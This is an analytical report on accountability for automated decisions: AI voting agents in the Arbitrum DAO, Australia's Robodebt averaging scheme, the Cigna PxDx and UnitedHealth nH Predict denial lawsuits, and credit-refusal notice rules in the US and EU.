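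The low turnout and the sudden rise were both visible in the public record. The member who objected had gone through past proposals and found that they averaged 16 voters, many of them already established delegates. But no one could tell from the record how many of the new votes reflected a person's choice. The agents wrote reasons for each vote, and users could read their own agent's reasons, but Event Horizon had not published them when it reported on the first half of the year. Members of the DAO saw only summaries in a channel for delegates.

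In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research organisation that votes on Arbitrum and had supported the original plan, asked members to vote on three options: leave the delegation alone, cut it to 100,000 ARB, or end it. L2BEAT considered agents worth trying but outside the original scope. Event Horizon supported holding the vote and left the amount to the members. Members chose the cut, and the signers who held the tokens began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury, according to the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. One voter there admitted that the DAO had never set clear targets, which made success hard to judge.

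The forum record shows that members removed nearly all of Event Horizon's voting power in June 2025, before the year was up. The time limit did not remove the rest. Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) lists 100,000 ARB still in Event Horizon's wallet at the end of December 2025, and according to a later foundation report, the tokens returned to the treasury only between April and June 2026. This record contradicts Shreves's account in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, in which the delegation expired around September 2025 and members declined to renew it, showing the value of time limits.

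The complaint had an effect because the members could recall the tokens. Before L2BEAT's proposal, Event Horizon had thanked the member who objected and carried on. The members did not have to prove that any agent had voted wrongly, and they could not have proved it from the record. They only had to decide that the programme was no longer the one they had approved. A tenant has no such power over the city's system and has to show that a particular refusal was wrong. Even on Arbitrum, the members voted only on who would control the tokens from then on, so the decisions in which the agents had taken part stood.

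## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. Each person had to show that the decision in their own case was wrong, although the fault lay in the rule behind all the debts. According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

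### Income averaging

Since July 2010, Australian law has tied many benefits to a person's income in each fortnight, so someone with irregular work may qualify for a different amount every two weeks. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare office. Employers reported wages to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), often as one total for a long period. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as a sign of a possible overpayment.

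Suppose someone earns $26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and claims a benefit from January to June. The employer reports the whole year as the period of employment, so the system divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights and calculates an income of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Income reported to Centrelink | None needed | $0 |
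| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |

For example, suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. With no income, the person qualifies for the full $500. With $1,000, the person would qualify for only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50. The system therefore finds an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in all, even though the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Centrelink would also have added a 10% "recovery fee". In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the judge Kyrou (2024) writes that there was no justification for this fee.

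Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. As Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy, it fails for casual workers, and especially for students, because the academic and tax years start at different times. Robodebt also left out a step that Centrelink had used when it matched its data against tax records before 2015. Kyrou recounts that a compliance officer examined the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for details.

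### A correct record of an unlawful rule

Centrelink could have kept a full decision record for the $5,850 debt. This one is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule matched | If averaged ATO income exceeds reported income and the recipient has not explained the difference, use the average |
| Data used | ATO total of $26,000 for 1 July to 30 June; recipient's reports of $0 for 13 fortnights |
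| Options considered | Use payslips instead: none received by the deadline |
| Outcome | Debt of $5,850, plus 10% |

Every entry is true, and the record would pass any check of its signature, policy digest or arithmetic, but the debt would still be invalid. The court's declaration in Murphy's judgment covers debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Under the law, the debt depended on what the person earned in a particular fortnight, which can't be worked out from an annual total.

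A "rule matched" or "policy matched" field can prove which rule a system applied, but not that the operator had the legal power to apply it. To find that out, somebody has to compare the rule with the statute, and more detail about the individual case will not help.

The tenant could argue that the city had broken its own rule, but Robodebt followed its rule exactly. Arguments like those Freiesleben and colleagues propose, which hold operators to their own standards, would therefore have been of limited use. Someone who found the right payslips could get their own debt corrected, but Centrelink would go on averaging everyone else's income.

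The government argued in court that some people with invalid debts had still been overpaid. It claimed it could keep the money they had repaid, even though it had calculated the debts unlawfully. The case settled before a judge could rule on this.

The record would still have had some value. A welfare lawyer who saw "$26,000 ÷ 26" could have spotted the flaw at once. The government also needed to know how it had calculated each debt when it later had to give money back, because the settlement sorted people into categories by method of calculation. Lawyers on both sides said they did not understand until about June 2020, seven months into the case, that there were several categories. They might have learned this sooner if the record had included a field for the method of calculation.

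### What Centrelink asked people to prove

In its first letter, Centrelink told people that the ATO's information differed from what they had reported. They had to confirm or update their income by a set date. Otherwise, Centrelink would rely on the ATO's information, and they might have to repay a debt. If they sent no information, or too little, Centrelink sent a second letter with the amount they owed and a mention of their right to a review. It could then take the money from their tax refunds or bank accounts.

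Recipients had to disprove the debts the government claimed they owed. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person might need payslips or bank statements from several years earlier, or a statement from a former employer. Murphy notes that many people had great difficulty getting them. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the tribunal that reviewed the debts, held that recipients had no duty to supply payslips to avoid a debt.

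The entry "none received by the deadline" is therefore also accurate but easy to misread. It would be the same for someone who accepted the debt, someone whose employer had closed, and someone who had moved house and never got the letter.

### The tribunal rulings

Anyone with a debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) to review it. Hearings at the tribunal's first tier were private, normally with only the applicant present, and the AAT did not publish the decisions.

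In one of these cases, Carney ordered the department that ran Centrelink to answer questions of law and invited it to the hearing, but nobody came. The department's written reply left two questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. In March 2017 Carney set the debt aside, holding that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law.

Many other tribunal members had doubts too. Kyrou, drawing on the later inquiry, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appealing against Carney's ruling, and the department did not appeal against the other adverse rulings. Its duties as a government litigant required it to mention Carney's decision in later cases, but it did not. It kept averaging because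 the tribunal's members did not all agree.

The disagreement was real, but the way to settle it was to appeal. People who had won their cases had no reason to do so, so it was up to the department to take those rulings to the second tier. The second tier usually published its decisions, which gave the department a motive not to appeal. In May 2018 the department was advised internally against challenging one ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

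Each tribunal ruling cancelled one person's debt but had no consequences beyond that case. There were 431 rulings for 433,000 people, or about one per thousand, so the department could absorb the losses without changing anything. Its secretary had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account but never heard about them. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the appeals branch later testified that nobody could read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year with a staff of 400. That is about 33 decisions per employee a year.

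### The Amato case

Deanna Amato's case went to the Federal Court, whose rulings the department could not ignore. Centrelink claimed $2,754 from her but sent its letters to an old address. She learned of the debt when Centrelink took her entire tax refund of $1,709, according to InnovationAus.

Victoria Legal Aid brought Amato's case. Centrelink cancelled the debt in September 2019, as the hearing approached, but her lawyers continued the case. In November the government conceded that the debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. The court's orders of 27 November stated that Centrelink had spread a year's income across 26 fortnights and had no evidence capable of proving the debt, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. Amato got her refund back with $92 in interest.

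Like Carney's ruling, the orders concerned one debt, but they were public and came from a court. That month the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income. In May 2020 it promised refunds. It had paid back $707.9 million by that November, when it settled a class action for a further $112 million.

### The Royal Commission and the second settlement

When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The documents that changed this assessment came out through a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The government gave the inquiry more than 958,000 documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

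They included warnings from before the scheme began. The passages quoted by Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, trace what happened to one of them:

- In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that the departments should work on it.
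- By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and stated falsely that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

Cabinet approved the scheme, so an audit trail of the kind Ojewale and colleagues recommend would have recorded a sign-off from the highest level of government. It would have revealed the legal problem only if it also held the legal advice and someone had compared that advice with the approval. The Royal Commission accordingly recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on that question.

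The documents also led two members of the class action to apply in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. No court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance.

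About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In the 2015 budget, the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

This time, people who repaid more than they lawfully owed can rely on the government's own records and receive $1,750 without submitting any evidence. Others with an averaged debt can receive $1,000 if they show that it harmed them, and anyone eligible can seek more through an individual assessment. People whose debts were based entirely on payslips or other details they had submitted get nothing, because those debts were lawful. The court expects the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the rest by July 2028.

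### Reforms and the missing law

The reforms have gone furthest in the tribunal system. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the AAT in October 2024, must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant. It can compel a department to attend a hearing, and its president must tell ministers about recurring faults. Kyrou would like to think that these powers would have exposed averaging by March 2017. He concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by settling, as Centrelink might have done with Amato, but the president could report the problem anyway.

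The Royal Commission recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and a body to audit the systems. It also wanted departments to release their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. This last measure is the most relevant to Robodebt, because an outside lawyer could have compared the averaging rule with the statute in 2015, before anyone received a debt.

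The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, but the law on automated decisions does not yet exist. A public consultation ended in January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. By early November it had still not said when a draft would appear, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

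Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would prohibit unlawful automation, generally bar software from making discretionary judgements, and require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The lower house was still considering the bill in November.

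From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that software makes or substantially informs, and the personal information it uses, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026). The information commissioner found that only 4 of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. But the new duty would not have required Centrelink to reveal that it divided annual income by 26. Centrelink could have complied by stating that it used tax data to identify overpayments.

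A newer system, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has caused a dispute over human control. Since November 2025, it has set older people's level of funding for care, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors can't override the result, and by July 2026 people had made 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews. By then the Senate had passed a bill to put the assessors' judgement first, but the lower house had not. As long as assessors can't override the tool, an assessor's name on a funding decision is not evidence that the assessor agreed with it.

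## Health insurance denials recommended by software

US health insurers often use software to pick out claims to refuse, then have a staff doctor approve the refusals. Unlike the Australian assessors, this doctor has the power to overrule the software. But whether the doctor reviews anything before signing is central to lawsuits against two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth.

Both cases depend on whether the care was medically necessary. An insurer may refuse to pay for care that a patient did not medically need, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first.

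### How PxDx matched tests to diagnoses

Cigna called its system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it from internal records and interviews with former employees. It worked roughly as follows:

1. A patient has a test, and the clinic bills Cigna with one code for the test and another for the diagnosis.
2. The software looks up the test in a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it.
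3. If the diagnosis is on the list, Cigna can pay automatically.
4. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, and each patient gets a letter.

The system made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often just paid. In 2014 it added a nerve test to the list after its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 new denials a year and save $2.4 million. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial, too little to pay for an individual review.

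A list like this may not fit a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test is the usual way to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The first denial letter had given him little more than the conclusion, but the second gave a specific reason he could challenge.

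### From a signature to 1.2 seconds

According to records ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

A single sign-off, like the caseworker's at 10:42 in the rent record, could not have revealed this. But if the same caseworker had approved another refusal two seconds earlier, there would have been almost no time in between to read the tenant's file. The caseworker could have read both files beforehand, so one short gap doesn't prove that a file went unread. Over thousands of cases, this explanation becomes less plausible because the reading has to fit into the working day.

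ProPublica published an average time per claim and monthly denial totals for individual doctors, but not time stamps for single claims. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who worked eight hours on each of them and did nothing else would have had just under 10 seconds per claim. This limit holds even if Cigna timed its doctors inaccurately, as long as it counted the denials correctly.

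Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It declined to give details. In the later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to help determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

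Cigna gives its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of the lawsuit filed. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial if they agreed with it. It also says they could work quickly because the policies already contained the medical evidence.

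This argument has some merit. If a policy covers a test for five diagnoses and the claim has a sixth, a doctor can confirm the mismatch quickly, and the denial may well be correct. The speed of the review does not show that the result was wrong, but it makes it very hard to believe that a doctor considered anything particular to the patient, such as van Terheyden's bone pain. Former employees familiar with the system told ProPublica that the medical directors did not see patients' records at all.

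Time stamps are weaker evidence that a doctor read a claim than that a doctor didn't. A log with four minutes between sign-offs would not prove that anyone read for four minutes, since a doctor can open a claim and leave the desk. An insurer that knew outsiders would check the intervals could also add a delay to the software. It would be better to pair the time stamps with the overrule rate, meaning the share of flagged claims that doctors decided to pay. ProPublica's figures cover only denials, so nobody can calculate this rate from them. Doctors who always agree with the software may always be right, but a patient then learns nothing from their signatures beyond what the software recommended.

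### The button and the missing letters

Patients insured by Cigna sued the company in California in July 2023. They said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using the PxDx software.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He reasoned that letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" does not satisfy the plan's plain language. California law also lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary, and Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The ruling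 does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because a judge at that stage has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. If the allegations hold up, however, the ruling means that a recorded approval is not enough.

Cigna's own records also affected which patients could challenge PxDx in this case. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the clinic, listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Cigna had no such letters on file for three of the six plaintiffs. The patients alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. Drozd found that PxDx had not handled those three plaintiffs' claims, so they could no longer challenge its use. If Cigna's files were incomplete, however, a missing letter would not show that PxDx wasn't used, and the patients had no second record,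 of the kind Zhao recommends, to check the files against.

The plaintiffs' complaint described a 2016 denial letter to a fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, that mentioned PxDx, though he said he learned what the system was only from ProPublica's 2023 article. Drozd held that the letter had given Rentsch enough notice to start the time limit under California's unfair competition law, so he had brought that claim too late. His claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members survived because its time limit depended on what he actually knew. A month later, Cigna denied having sent him a letter about that treatment on or around the date in question. If Rentsch had held a signed receipt, it could have settled whether Cigna sent the letter, but he would not have learned from it that "PxDx" meant a doctor might not open his file.

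Cigna maintains that its denial letters give the specific reason, the policy applied and the way to appeal. Even if they do, a patient who reads that a medical director found a test unnecessary will naturally assume that the director looked at their case. The letters leave out how the director signed off on the denial, which is what the lawsuit is about.

### nH Predict and the date of the next review

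UnitedHealth's tool is used for longer and more expensive care. After a hospital stay, an older patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Many such patients have Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which renamed itself Home & Community Care in 2024, manages this care for UnitedHealth's plans, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

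The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will stay, where they will go afterwards, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover, and how likely they are to return to hospital. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help plan the discharge and set the date for checking whether the patient still needs to stay. On that date, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician. The company says that only the physician can end coverage, and that its physicians do so using Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

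The patients who are suing say the tool replaced the physicians, but it could influence coverage even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. Suppose nH Predict estimates that one patient needs 14 days of care and another needs 21, when both need 20. If the coordinator schedules each review for the estimated date, the first patient could be denied coverage on day 14, while the second wouldn't face a possible denial until after recovering. The physician who reviews the first case may never see the estimate, and the record of the denial could be accurate without mentioning it.

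An auditor could also use time stamps to test for this, but would need three dates for each patient: the discharge date nH Predict estimated, the date of the review and the date coverage ended. Even a detailed physician's sign-off contains only one of these. If coverage tended to end on or near the estimated date, even for patients who recovered more slowly than expected, the estimate was probably used for more than planning. If the end dates followed the patients' progress instead, UnitedHealth's account would be much more plausible.

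### What the lawsuits have obtained

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the patients documents from 2017 onwards about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it meant the tool to replace physicians. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators. It does not have to hand over the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines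 behind nH Predict, because the court was not persuaded that these bear on a contract claim.

That makes sense for this claim, since a company can break a promise of human review even if its algorithm works well. It also means the lawsuit may end without anyone outside UnitedHealth learning whether the estimates were any good. The fault in Robodebt was in the rule itself, and in this case the rule remains undisclosed.

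The court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to look at documents from before and after the change, but it doesn't show how much the tool contributed, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time.

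Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave UnitedHealth more time to comply in the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set the current timetable. In the Cigna case, the two sides proposed new dates in August in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

| | Cigna and PxDx | UnitedHealth and nH Predict |
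|---|---|---|
| Documents handed over | Nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026 | Nearly 55,000 pages by February 2026, before the court ordered more |
| Request to represent all affected patients | 29 October 2026, as proposed | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Trial | 30 November 2027 | Ready around 6 December 2027 |

Two of the six original plaintiffs remain in the California case against Cigna after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers share documents and witnesses. By late August they had questioned a Cigna representative and several other witnesses under oath.

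Neither case has so far produced a judgment that a particular denial was wrong, and neither is well suited to producing one. Drozd dismissed the California patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. In Minnesota, one of the patients' main theories is that members overpaid for their insurance. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members paid premiums for a promised review process and got a cheaper one. Under that theory, a member could have overpaid even if the denial was medically correct.

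### Appeals, and the denials that nobody appealed

A patient who wants the bill paid has to appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to a company document that ProPublica saw. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would rather pay a few hundred dollars than argue.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiles figures from government data. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) reports that insurers refused 6.4% of requests for approval in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. By contrast, patients with plans bought on the federal government's insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered, according to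 KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025).

It is tempting to read the first set of figures as an error rate of 82%. They don't support that, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 appeals succeed. The overall error rate depends on the 900 denials that nobody appealed:

| Wrong denials among the 900 | Wrong denials in total | Error rate |
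|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8% |
| 90 | 170 | 17% |
| 450 | 530 | 53% |
| 720 | 800 | 80% |

The error rate equals the success rate only in the last row, where the denials that nobody appealed are wrong just as often as the others. In general, if *a* is the share of denials appealed, *s* the success rate and *q* the unknown error rate among the rest, then:

error rate = a × s + (1 − a) × q

With KFF's Medicare Advantage figures, *a* × *s* is about 9.6%. Even if every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.6% to about 98%.

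The original complaint against UnitedHealth inferred nH Predict's error rate from appealed denials alone. It alleged an error rate of 90% because more than nine in ten of those denials were reversed, but it also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appealed. Together, these figures show errors in about 0.18% of denials, and whether the rest were correct is unknown.

It is hard to guess whether appealed denials are more or less sound than the rest. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials sounder on average. But people also give up on wrong denials because they are ill, the bill is small or the letter has too little information for them to argue with. A successful appeal also doesn't always prove that the insurer made a mistake. If a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code and corrects it on appeal, the insurer decided correctly on the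 data it had.

To find *q*, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If they checked 100 of the 900 and found 10 wrong, the second row of the table would be the best estimate. They would need the patients' medical records, not just the codes that PxDx compared.

### What the newer rules ask insurers to record

A stronger California law took effect in January 2025. The rule that only a qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary now explicitly covers insurers' use of "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would matter little whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. The insurer must describe its use and oversight of the tool in written policies and let the state regulator inspect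 it. A denial must include a clear explanation, the criteria used and the clinical reasons.

Since January 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes, and to have a physician or other professional with relevant expertise review a denial. In guidance from February 2024, the agency said that software may help predict the length of a stay but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending it. The insurer must first reassess the patient and must give specific reasons in its notice. An insurer that follows this guidance should have a dated clinical assessment on file for every stay it cuts short, which is worth requesting in an appeal.

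Neither set of rules sets a minimum time for a review or requires insurers to log how long one took. Experiments would have to test whether more time would lead reviewers to overrule software more often. From 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have to publish how many requests for advance approval they refuse, how many they approve on appeal, and the average time between a request and a decision. That average measures how long patients wait, so an insurer whose doctors sign denials in 1.2 seconds could report the same figure as one whose doctors read every file.

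## Credit refusals in the United States and the European Union

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, has required US lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Applicants get a short list of these within weeks. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over many kinds of automated decisions, including credit refusals. They can demand a fuller explanation than US applicants get, but one woman in Vienna spent years in court trying to obtain it.

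### The American notice of reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must come with the principal reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them. Citing internal policies or telling the applicant that their score was too low isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered and include every principal one. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

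However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant moved too recently. The CFPB also considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help.

These rules apply whether software or a person refuses the loan. If an application passes the software's check and an employee then turns it down, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, even if the software had scored the same factors. If the score is borderline and an employee makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both the score and the employee's review. A lender therefore has to know what its employees reviewed.

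### From a score to four reasons

Suppose a lender scores applications for car loans by adding up points for six factors, and refuses anyone with fewer than 180. An applicant gets 162. To choose which reasons to give for the refusal, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. The CFPB describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average for applicants who scored 180 or slightly more, and the other with the average for all applicants. The lender then lists the factors on which this applicant fell furthest below the average.

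The figures below are invented, with the applicant's surplus or shortfall in brackets.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 28 | 48 (−20) | 55 (−27) |
| Share of card limits used | 30 | 34 (−4) | 50 (−20) |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 32 (−12) | 34 (−14) |
| Time in current job | 14 | 23 (−9) | 25 (−11) |
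| Recent applications for credit | 16 | 22 (−6) | 24 (−8) |
| Income | 54 | 23 (+31) | 32 (+22) |
| Total | 162 | 182 | 220 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the four reasons are payment history, length of credit history, time in current job and recent applications for credit. If it compares the applicant with all applicants, the share of card limits used becomes the second reason and recent applications drop off the list. Both notices would comply, but the second might lead the applicant to start paying off their credit cards, which the first would give them no reason to do.

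A ranking of shortfalls does not show which change would have been enough for approval. The applicant was 18 points short, so if paying off every card would have added only 15, the lender would still have refused.

For a scorecard like this, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP in its usual form. The points add up, so the order in which SHAP adds the factors makes no difference. Many machine-learning models have no fixed points for each factor, and a lender that uses such a model needs SHAP or something like it to find the main reasons. The CFPB allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison it describes. Those two comparisons can give different results, so it is hard to know which methods this excludes.

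The applicant sees none of the arithmetic. The notice would list four short phrases, without the points, the averages or the pass mark.

### Seeing and disputing the credit file

Suppose the score for payment history is low because the applicant's record includes a late payment by someone with a similar name. The lender bought this information from a credit reporting agency, a company that compiles and sells reports on people's debts and payments. With the correct record, the applicant would have scored 50 for payment history and 184 in total, enough to get the loan.

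The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants a way to find errors in their credit reports. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the Federal Trade Commission explained that a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them that they can get a free copy from the agency and dispute anything inaccurate. According to RegAlert, the lender must also name the agency and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The applicant therefore has to combine the lender's reasons with the agency's data.

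If the lender used a credit score, the notice must include that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. These factors explain the score, which may be only one of the things the lender considered, so the CFPB does not accept them as the reasons for the refusal. An applicant can receive the list of factors and the list of reasons together and easily confuse them.

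The free report also shows the file as it is when the applicant requests it, and the file may have changed since the lender checked it. Correcting the file does not reverse the refusal, so the applicant has to persuade the lender to reconsider, or apply again. To prove that the error decided the outcome, the applicant would have to show that 22 more points would have been enough. That requires the scorecard and the pass mark, which the lender keeps.

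A refused borrower's rights depend on where the lender got the data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the record came from the lender's own files, the lender does not have to disclose an outside source, and there may be no agency report for the borrower to request.

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account and give them a way to correct it, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). That should include the bank's own records as well as a credit agency's. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

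### How many files had errors in 2012

Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to measure the accuracy of credit reports, and the main results date from December 2012. With the help of a study associate, 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three major agencies. They were encouraged to dispute any possible error that could affect their credit standing. The FTC sent the reports with possible errors of this kind to FICO, which calculates credit scores, for rescoring. After the disputes, the FTC compared the old reports with new ones and calculated how much any corrections changed each person's score.

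The law firm Hunton reports that 26% of the volunteers identified at least one error that might affect their score, and that 5% had errors that could have led to worse terms for loans or insurance. About one in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, according to the trade publication insideARM.

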